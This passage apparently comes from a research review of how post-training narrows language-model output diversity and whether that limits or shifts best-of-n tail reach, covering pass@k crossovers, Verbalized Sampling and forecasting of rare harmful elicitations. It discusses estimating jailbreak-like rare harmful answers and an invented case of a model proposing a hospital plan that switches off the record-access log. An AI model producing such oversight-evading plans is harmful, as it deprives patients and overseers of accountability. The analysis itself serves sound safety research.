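Separate calls still produce independent lists, so statistical rules that assume independence apply to lists. If 200 lists of five answers contain no hit, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the chance that a list contains one. The 1,000 answers are not independent, so they don't justify a limit of 0.3% per answer.

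### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who identified typicality bias as a cause of collapse, proposed a variant of listing called Verbalized Sampling. The prompt asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. In their account, a post-trained model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. If asked for one joke, it gives one famous joke, but a typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes has to contain different jokes.

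They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 outputs per prompt from several commercial and open models. The first three columns of the table give diversity, measured as semantic distance, as a percentage. The last column gives the share of correct answers that appeared at least once among 100 outputs, based on 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state.

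| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Correct answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 10% |
| One answer per turn of a conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 | 51% |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 64% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 67% |
| Verbalized Sampling after step-by-step thinking | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 | 68% |

Verbalized Sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over single answers, but by this measure most of the gain comes from asking for a list. A plain list achieves about 60% of the improvement on stories, two thirds on poems, nearly 90% on jokes and about 95% on the questions with many correct answers. Asking for probabilities as well adds a smaller improvement, most visible in the longer creative texts.

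In human ratings, asking for a list achieved most of Verbalized Sampling's gain in diversity over single answers for jokes, but not for poems or stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), raters gave pairs of jokes an average of 1.83 with single answers, 2.93 with lists and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. For poems the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, and for stories 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06.

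The basic version of the method lowered quality in tests by Zhang and colleagues, although they say that the method increases diversity without harming quality. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, the average quality score fell by 4.3 points for two smaller models and by 2.7 points for two larger ones, with typical scores in the sixties. The version with step-by-step thinking avoided this loss, and a version spread over several conversation turns improved quality. On the questions with many correct answers, the share of correct outputs fell from 100% to 96%. These are all averages, so they don't show whether the best of 30 poems written with the method was better than the best of 30 written separately.

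The team also applied Verbalized Sampling to Tulu 3, a family of post-trained models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. The base model's diversity on poems was 45.4. After preference optimisation, prompting for single answers gave a diversity of 10.8, or 24% of the base model's level, while Verbalized Sampling gave 67%. The post-trained model could still produce much of the lost variety, but a third of the base model's diversity remained missing.

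### Are the stated probabilities accurate?

The best evidence for the stated probabilities comes from one question, in which Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the US states. They averaged its stated probabilities over ten trials and compared the result with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text. The two distributions were close, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

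This shows that the model can describe roughly how common the states are in ordinary text, but not that the numbers describe its own output distribution. In another example, separate requests for a coffee joke kept producing the same joke about a mugging, while Verbalized Sampling returned five other jokes with stated probabilities between 0.06 and 0.15. If those were the chances of getting each joke from the original request, the separate requests would have produced them often.

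The stated probabilities also differ from how often answers appear in the lists. A list normally includes each answer once, whether the model labels it 0.2 or 0.002. Zhang and colleagues also ignored the labels and counted the answers that appeared. Measured this way, the average KL divergence from the training text over all 40 questions was 3.5, far better than the 14.4 for single answers but only slightly better than the 4.3 for plain lists.

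The evidence is even weaker for rare answers, because the KL divergence weights each error by probability. If the model understated the probability of a one-in-10,000 answer by a factor of ten, the divergence would hardly change. A prompt can still usefully request unusual answers by asking for responses with stated probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01, and lower thresholds did produce more varied text with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the stated probabilities are too poorly supported to use in the tail-reach formula. The probability of a hit has to come from counting outputs or from the model's token probabilities.

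### Larger post-trained models write less varied stories

A May 2026 experiment in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested whether prompting can make a post-trained model's output as varied as its base model's. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model then labeled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. The diversity score is the entropy of these labels, averaged over the attributes.

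Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones, so the gap was widest for the largest models. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt on the tuned models: a direct request, a request for ideas followed by a story based on them, and a request for 2, 8 or 32 different stories in one context. Asking for many stories at once helped most, and with the Llama models it kept diversity roughly constant across sizes. But with every kind of prompt, the tuned models' stories were less varied than the base model's.

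This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more from Verbalized Sampling, which the story experiment did not test, because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues measured the gain over single answers in commercial models, where they had no base model for comparison. A large model can gain more than a small one from a better prompt and still end up further below its base model. In the Tulu test, which did include the base model, Verbalized Sampling also fell short of the base model.

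The base models may have had an advantage in the story experiment because they write more incoherent or off-topic text, which also counts as variety under the labels. Some of the gap may therefore be variety that nobody wants to recover.

A second experiment in the same study suggests why choosing an idea first was not enough. The researchers trained small models from scratch on text with short tags for topic, location and other features. They then post-trained the models to write responses that fit given tags, but did not train them on which tags to choose. The largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, had a diversity score of 8.30 when it wrote its own tags before each story and 7.01 when it skipped them. An ordinary base model scored 8.56 before standard fine-tuning and 6.88 after it.

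Planning first can therefore restore most of the variety if the plans themselves are still varied. An ordinary post-trained model's plans may be narrow, because the model has already been through the training that narrowed its answers. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that ideas from four different models worked better than the model's own.

### Forecasting rare behaviours across prompts

The mixture argument does not determine how good the best prompt in a large collection will be. A sample of 100 prompts may contain none that often gives a certain output, while a collection of 100,000 contains several. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use the small sample to estimate how often the best prompt in the larger collection would give that output. They wanted to predict harmful behaviour that appears only after a model has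 received far more requests than its developers could test.

For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model's response shows the behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. This gives much more information than one response per prompt, because a prompt with a probability of one in a million and a prompt with one in a thousand would usually both show nothing. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

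−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory. If the upper tail of −log(−log p) behaves like that of a Gaussian or exponential distribution, the highest values follow this pattern. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and extend the curve to larger n.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 exceeds an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and one in 1,000 exceeds 10^-3. This tenfold increase in n halves −log Q. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed about 3% and one in 100,000 about 18%. The forecast can therefore predict a prompt that often produces the behaviour even though none of the tested prompts did.

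In the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers gave these prompts to four Claude models, two post-trained and two base, and used the token probabilities to compute the probability of a particular harmful answer. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared its predictions with results for much larger sets. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, next to the error of a simpler method that fits one bell curve to the scores of all the tested prompts.

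| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Single bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one hit with one draw per prompt, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row uses the probability of a key word in the answer instead of the whole answer. The third row is the tail reach of a set of varied prompts, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). It can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce the behaviour, because many small probabilities add up.

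An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger samples helped. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for safety, and the method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

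Many different texts can contain the same harmful information, so the probability of one exact answer understates the risk. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 responses per prompt and counted those that contained a keyword. The average error in the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But the probabilities in this test were much larger, which leaves less room for errors of many orders of magnitude.

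The fit depends on only ten prompts, so an unusual sample can change it a lot, and a small sample may not reach far enough into the tail for the assumed pattern to hold. The largest sets in the tests were at most about a thousand times as large as the samples, far smaller than the billions of requests that deployed models receive. The method also requires the later prompts to come from the same source as the tested ones, so it cannot be used to forecast the results of an attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal, or of a search that keeps improving its best prompt.

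## Whether low diversity limits tail reach or moves it

Higher temperatures and varied prompts restore part of the variety that post-training removes. Whether a best-of-n sampler needs that variety depends on what happened to the outputs it is looking for. The case that it does need it can be set out in three steps:

1. Post-training concentrates a model's outputs on a few answers to each prompt.
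2. A sample of n responses therefore contains fewer distinct outputs.
3. A given tail event, such as a program that passes every test, is therefore less likely to appear in the sample.

The measurements on Olmo 3 and other models support step 1, and step 2 usually follows from it, but step 3 doesn't follow. Suppose a base model produces one particular program with a small bug with probability 0.5 and a correct program with probability 0.001. Training raises these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01. A sample of 1,000 now contains far fewer distinct programs, but the chance that it includes a correct one has risen from 63% to almost 100%.

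The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that training made the event less likely, but the tail-reach formula then gives the conclusion without steps 1 and 2. Those steps are still evidence when nothing else is known about an event. In the example, the combined probability of all programs other than the buggy one fell from a half to a tenth, so a rare program that nothing in training favoured has probably become rarer.

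On one view, post-training moves tail reach towards the outputs that rewards or demonstrations favour and away from the rest. A rival view is that the lost outputs were mostly bad, so losing them does little to reduce the chance of sampling a good one.

### A narrower distribution can reach further

Suppose a scorer rates responses to one prompt. The base model's scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After post-training, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The table gives the expected highest score among n samples.

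| n | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| 20,000 | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 4.19 |

The tuned model's expected best score is 2 plus half of the base model's, so the two are equal when the base model's reaches 4, at about 18,500 samples. With fewer samples, the less varied tuned model has the higher expected best score.

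The two models can also be compared at fixed scores. The tuned model exceeds 3 in 2.3% of draws, about 17 times as often as the base model (0.13%). Both models exceed 4 about once in 32,000 draws. The base model exceeds 5 once in 3.5 million draws and the tuned model once in a billion. Training has therefore made the model more likely to exceed any score below 4 and less likely to exceed any score above 4. If the scale ends at 4 or lower, as it might for a test suite that a program can pass completely, the tuned model does better at every n.

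The crossover depends heavily on the tuned model's spread, falling to about 1,400 samples with a standard deviation of 0.4 and rising to about 2 million with 0.6. The example also assumes that the scorer makes no mistakes and that both distributions stay Gaussian four standard deviations or more from the mean. A hundred samples are too few to confirm the shape of the tails. If 1% of the tuned model's responses still followed the base distribution, its chance of scoring above 5 would be about four times higher.

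### Base models overtake in mathematics

Coverage of mathematics problems is a demanding test of the view that low diversity moves tail reach rather than limiting it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards correct answers, and coverage counts them, so if training extends reach for any outputs, it should do so for correct answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the gain disappears at large k. They compared the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter Qwen2.5 base models and the 8 billion parameter Llama 3.1 with versions that another team had trained by RL on GSM8K and MATH. Each pair received the same prompts, without worked examples, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The trained models were ahead with one sample, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark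 with tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Two other RL models, chosen for their strong results on competition problems, also fell behind as k grew, despite an initial lead of nearly 30 points.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions its base model could already produce, but narrows the range of problems the model can solve. They report that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can widen that range. Their claim applies to realistic numbers of samples (k up to about 1,000), not to unlimited sampling.

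As in the Olmo study, top-p sampling may have contributed to the result by removing rare correct answers that the trained models could still give.

### Does a large k reward guessing?

When answers are short, a model can also be right by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) gives an example from OMEGA, a set of generated mathematics problems. One of its probability tasks has only 30 different answers in the test set. The starting model solved every problem at least once within 8,192 attempts, but random guesses among the 30 answers would do the same.

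They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose model A solves each problem in half of its attempts, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. A covers all problems at τ = 0.2 and none at τ = 0.8, while B covers half at both thresholds.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. For one problem with success probability p, the tail reach 1 − (1 − p)^k is the integral of its slope, k(1 − τ)^(k−1), from 0 to p. Averaging over problems gives

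pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

Every threshold has the same weight at k = 1, but at k = 256, 95% of the weight is on thresholds below 1.2%, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether a model solves a problem at least occasionally.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several RL methods and tested the resulting models on OMEGA problems that differed from the training problems. The table gives averages over five tasks.

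| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov, designed to preserve exploration | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

On the probability task, the starting model had much higher coverage than the trained models at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply when τ rose from below 1% to 2.5%. The starting model had already been post-trained, so this comparison doesn't show how a true base model would do.

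The objection is strong for questions with multiple-choice or small whole-number answers, but weak for programs and formal proofs, which are very hard to get right by chance. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' rare successes on these problems, although the AIME sample is tiny.

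Cover@τ also excludes the rare successes that a tail search is meant to find. A problem with a 1% success rate counts as unsolved at τ = 0.2, yet 256 attempts solve it 92% of the time. If a proof checker can identify a correct attempt, the low success rate only means that more attempts are needed. Reliability matters much more when nobody can tell which attempt is correct, and Cover@τ is then the better guide.

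### Up to ten samples

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found no consistent diversity collapse when they compared four reasoning models with the models they were trained from. The table gives the change in coverage, in percentage points, for three of them.

| Model and benchmark | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2024 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
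| DeepScaleR, AMC 2023 | +6.1 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought, AIME 2024 | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| S1.1-7B, AIME 2024 | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |

They write that coverage at larger k fell only where pass@1 also fell. The second and third rows contradict this, though the losses are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a loss of 3.6 points is about one problem.

The study doesn't show what happens at larger k. DeepScaleR's lead on AIME 2024 had almost vanished by ten samples, as one would expect just before a crossover. DeepScaleR and II-Thought were trained from a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and S1.1-7B from an instruction-tuned model, so none of the three started from a base model. S1.1-7B, the only one trained by SFT instead of RL, was also the only one whose lead grew with k.

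### Which crossovers are real?

Two coverage curves can cross by chance. Error bars at each k don't solve this, because estimates at neighbouring k reuse the same responses and so tend to be wrong together. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) instead computes a band that should contain the whole true difference curve 95% of the time. The band comes from repeatedly reweighting the problems at random, with each problem given the same weight at every k. A crossover counts as established only if the entire band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

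Yang applied this test to nine public RLVR models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Four of the models were among those behind Yue and colleagues' results. Only one crossover passed, narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing several models. These data were too weak to establish the crossovers, but they don't show that the crossovers were false.

The token limit mattered a great deal because a response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR with its starting model on a set of 1,000 problems.

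| Token limit | Starting model cut off | DeepScaleR cut off | Crossover up to k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | visible but not established |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | loss established at larger k |

The short limit hid the crossover by putting the starting model at a disadvantage. Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit. The two with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR and ProRL, fell behind their starting model between about 10 and 60 samples. The test did not establish a loss for the two 7-billion-parameter models with up to 128 samples.

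The DeepScaleR results therefore explain part of the disagreement in the literature. The model gains at k = 1, is about level at k = 10 on AIME 2024, and falls behind at some point between k = 11 and k = 61 on Yang's problems. A study that stops at ten samples and one that continues to 128 can reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both be correct.

### Some rare answers gain and others vanish

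Yang's results on individual problems fit the view that tail reach moves. The model that both DeepScaleR and ProRL started from solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. When Yang split the attempts into two halves, the contrast appeared in both, so sampling noise didn't cause it.

The pattern also holds for rarer answers. Yang looked at problems that a starting model solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts. When the trained model still solved them, its success rate was typically two to seven times as high. But the trained model had no observed successes on 2% to 3% of the problems that a starting model could solve, and these accounted for the whole loss at large k.

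A small example shows how a few such problems can outweigh the gains. Suppose a base model solves two problems 1% of the time each, and training raises one to 5% and lowers the other to 0.01%. The average success rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%, and coverage with ten samples doubles from 10% to 20%. But with 256 samples, the base model's coverage is 92% and the trained model's is 51%. The improved problem adds little because the base model would nearly always have solved it. The two models have equal coverage at about 66 samples.

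On the problems that vanished, over 99% of the trained model's responses ended normally with a final answer, so the token limit did not cause the failures. The responses converged on one wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. Yang also gave the trained model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from, and it still failed on most of these problems. These results fit Zhou's account better than a general loss of variety. In that account, the model settles on a wrong answer during training because it hardly ever samples the right one. Zhou concludes that a sharper distribution helps on easy problems, but that variety needs to be protected on borderline ones.

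The kind of training also matters. Yang trained several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 samples each. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at about 200 samples and stayed behind, while the version trained by SFT was ahead of the base model throughout. This counts against the argument that low diversity limits tail reach, because SFT was the stage that removed most of the diversity in Olmo 3. The two results come from different models and different demonstrations, so they don't prove that SFT can lower diversity and raise coverage at the same time. But the size of a diversity loss is a poor guide to what happens at large k, because demonstrations can supply correct solutions that RL would hardly ever sample.

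### Rewarding variety among correct answers

In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward instead of the training method. Their system, DIVER, generates eight responses per problem and gives each correct one a small bonus for differing from the others in wording or in the formulas it uses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and measured coverage with up to 1,024 samples.

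| Benchmark and model | k = 128 | k = 256 | k = 512 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, base | 63.3% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2024, GRPO | 70.0% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2024, DIVER | 76.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025, base | 40.0% | 56.7% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 60.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2025, DIVER | 63.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% |

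DIVER stayed ahead of the base model throughout, so the base model does not always overtake an RL-trained model by k = 1,024. Hu and colleagues write that all the RL methods they tested substantially improved on the base model, but on AIME 2024 at k = 1,024, GRPO and one other method scored below it. Each benchmark has 30 problems, so GRPO's deficit there is one problem and DIVER's lead is two, which is too small a difference to rank the methods with confidence.

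GRPO's responses were more varied than DIVER's on both of the study's measures (0.81 against 0.70 for wording and 0.58 against 0.48 for formulas), but DIVER had the higher average coverage with eight samples, 60.8% against 57.4%. When the researchers gave the bonus to wrong answers too, responses became much longer and test accuracy fell badly. In these comparisons, more variety brought more coverage only when it was variety among correct answers.

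### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues asked whether a model can keep the accuracy that RL brings without losing coverage at large k. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, with no prior supervised fine-tuning, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

They then built a hybrid that runs both models at every step. If the two models agree on the most probable next token, the hybrid samples from the base model. If they disagree, it takes the RL model's top choice. The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, but each token taken from the RL model became part of the text that the base model continued. The hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's and almost as long as the RL model's.

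| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, RL | 28.3% | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2% | 51.7% | 72.5% |

With the smaller model, RL nearly doubled accuracy on a single attempt, but its lead over the base model had disappeared by 256 attempts. The hybrid kept most of the accuracy gain and solved more problems at large k. At k = 256, it led the RL model by 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (−0.3 to 10.7). Because the second interval includes zero, Zhang and colleagues claim an advantage over the RL model but leave the comparison with the base model open.

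Mixing whole responses matched the hybrid's accuracy on one attempt but gave lower coverage. When each attempt came from the RL model with probability 0.92 and otherwise from the base model, coverage at k = 256 was 61.5%. About 20 of the 256 attempts in such a mixture come from the base model, too few to find many of its rare solutions.

The hybrid was also more varied than the RL model. Across sixteen responses to a problem, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings, the RL model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7. The number of different final answers changed much less, from 9.4 with the base model to 8.0 with the RL model and 8.8 with the hybrid. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown that the loss of diversity caused the difference in coverage.

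The limit of 8,192 tokens per response is another possible cause. The RL model's responses averaged 6,504 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model's. In Yang's test of DeepScaleR, a short limit hurt the starting model more, but here it may have hurt the RL model more. The hybrid's responses were nearly as long as the RL model's, however, so the limit probably doesn't explain the hybrid's lead. The hybrid also uses more compute per attempt, because both models process every token.

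Another test in the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of concentration. The researchers sampled from the base model with its whole-response probabilities raised to the fourth power, which sharpens the distribution without any training. On MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, while problems solved within eight attempts fell from 408 to 400 out of 500. On AIME, RL roughly doubled accuracy, but sharpening brought no consistent gain. Concentration alone therefore slightly reduced coverage, as the limiting argument predicts, but RL did more than concentrate the distribution.

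### One long answer in place of several short ones

In mathematics a response is right or wrong, but on open questions a tuned model may seem less varied because each of its answers already contains what several base-model answers would say. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. Each model responded five times to each of 434 questions on disputed topics, such as whether dinosaurs were on Noah's ark, and 50 open requests for information or advice.

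On the disputed questions, the average word overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after post-training. The answers also became about eleven times as long. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. Lake and colleagues call this a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers give different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

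Lake and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge how helpful each base-model answer was and whether a chat answer contained its content. The base-model answers with the most content missing from the chat answers tended to be unhelpful. Some were irrelevant, such as a block of data in a programming format. They conclude that post-training suppressed little useful information.

This is good evidence that some of the lost variety was worthless, and that counting distinct answers can understate what a tuned model offers. But five answers per question can reveal only fairly common content. If the base model gives a useful idea once in 1,000 answers, a sample of five would include it about 0.5% of the time, so the study could not have detected its loss. Karouzos and colleagues found that correct answers also became more alike in mathematics and code, so not all of the lost variety came from poor answers.

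Combining several approaches in one answer also works only for some tasks. An answer that mentions four ways to treat a bad back may be more useful than four separate answers. But a program, or a plan that someone will carry out, has to commit to one approach. A tuned model may therefore be more likely to mention an unusual approach but less likely to work it out in full, and these are separate tail events.

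### Three kinds of rare plan

Suppose a user asks for a plan to move a hospital's records to a new computer system. Under the base model, three unusual kinds of plan each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The first rehearses the whole move on a copy of the records, which the reward favours. The second starts with the smallest ward and earns the same reward as an ordinary plan. The third saves time by switching off the log of who opens which record, which the reward penalises. A standard step-by-step plan has a base probability of 20% and earns a good reward, and all remaining plans earn zero.

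The table applies the exponential formula for penalised RL, with β = 0.1. All the numbers are invented.

| Plan | Reward | Base probability | Tuned probability | In 1,000 base samples | In 1,000 tuned samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3 | 20% | 82% | certain | certain |
| Rehearsal | 0.4 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 89 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Smallest ward first | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,900 | 63% | 19% |
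| Log switched off | −0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 720,000 | 63% | 0.1% |

The tuned model is much less varied, since one kind of plan now makes up 82% of its output. For the rehearsal plan, 1,000 tuned samples are still equivalent to about 11,000 base samples. For the plan that starts with the smallest ward, they are equivalent to about 200 base samples, and for the plan that switches off the log, they are equivalent to between one and two. No measure of overall diversity could distinguish these cases, because all three probabilities belong to the same distribution.

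The plan that starts with the smallest ward becomes rarer even though the reward doesn't penalize it, because the rewarded plans take most of its probability. The argument that low diversity limits tail reach is strongest in this case, since someone who wants a kind of plan that training never considered should expect it to have become rarer too.

Real training may not follow the table. A reward model has to estimate the value of plans that were rare or absent in its training data, and it may score a harmful one too highly. A safety argument based on human-like plans has to allow for this. Best-of-1,000 makes a plan at most 1,000 times as likely as it is under the model that generates the samples. If training has already made a harmful plan 11 times as likely as it was under the base model, the limit relative to the base model is 11,000. If training has instead successfully penalised such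 plans, 1,000 samples from the trained model are far safer than 1,000 from the base model.

The closest evidence from multi-step tasks comes from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), which tested models that use tools. In one category of tasks, the base model solved 36.3% on a single attempt and the RL model solved 33.5%. They were level at about four attempts, and the RL model was 4 percentage points ahead at 64. This reverses the pattern that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. The paper concludes that RL enabled the model to solve problems that the base model could not solve however many times it was sampled. A lead at 64 attempts doesn't establish that, since the base model might catch up with more attempts, but it shows that base models don't always gain more from extra samples.

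These experiments count completed tasks. None of the coverage studies discussed here measures how likely a given kind of plan is before and after post-training. To measure that, a study would have to define the kind of plan in advance, then estimate its probability for each prompt under the base model and the tuned model, using the same sampling settings. For best-of-n, it would also have to estimate the chance that the scorer picks such a plan when the sample contains one.

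In the invented example, if we drew 10,000 samples from each model, we would expect about 10 rehearsal plans from the base model and about 110 from the tuned one, enough to show a clear gain. The tuned model's samples would include about two plans that start with the smallest ward, enough to suggest a loss but not to measure it well. They would almost certainly include no plan that switches off the log. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.0003 on the probability of such a plan, which is 200 times the true value.

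A researcher with access to both models' token probabilities could do better by starting from the base model's samples. For each sampled plan of the chosen kind, they would divide its probability under the tuned model by that under the base model. The average of these ratios estimates how much more or less likely that kind of plan has become. For long plans, a few extreme ratios can dominate the average. The method can also miss plans of the same kind that only the tuned model tends to write, so a low estimate would need checking against samples from the tuned model.
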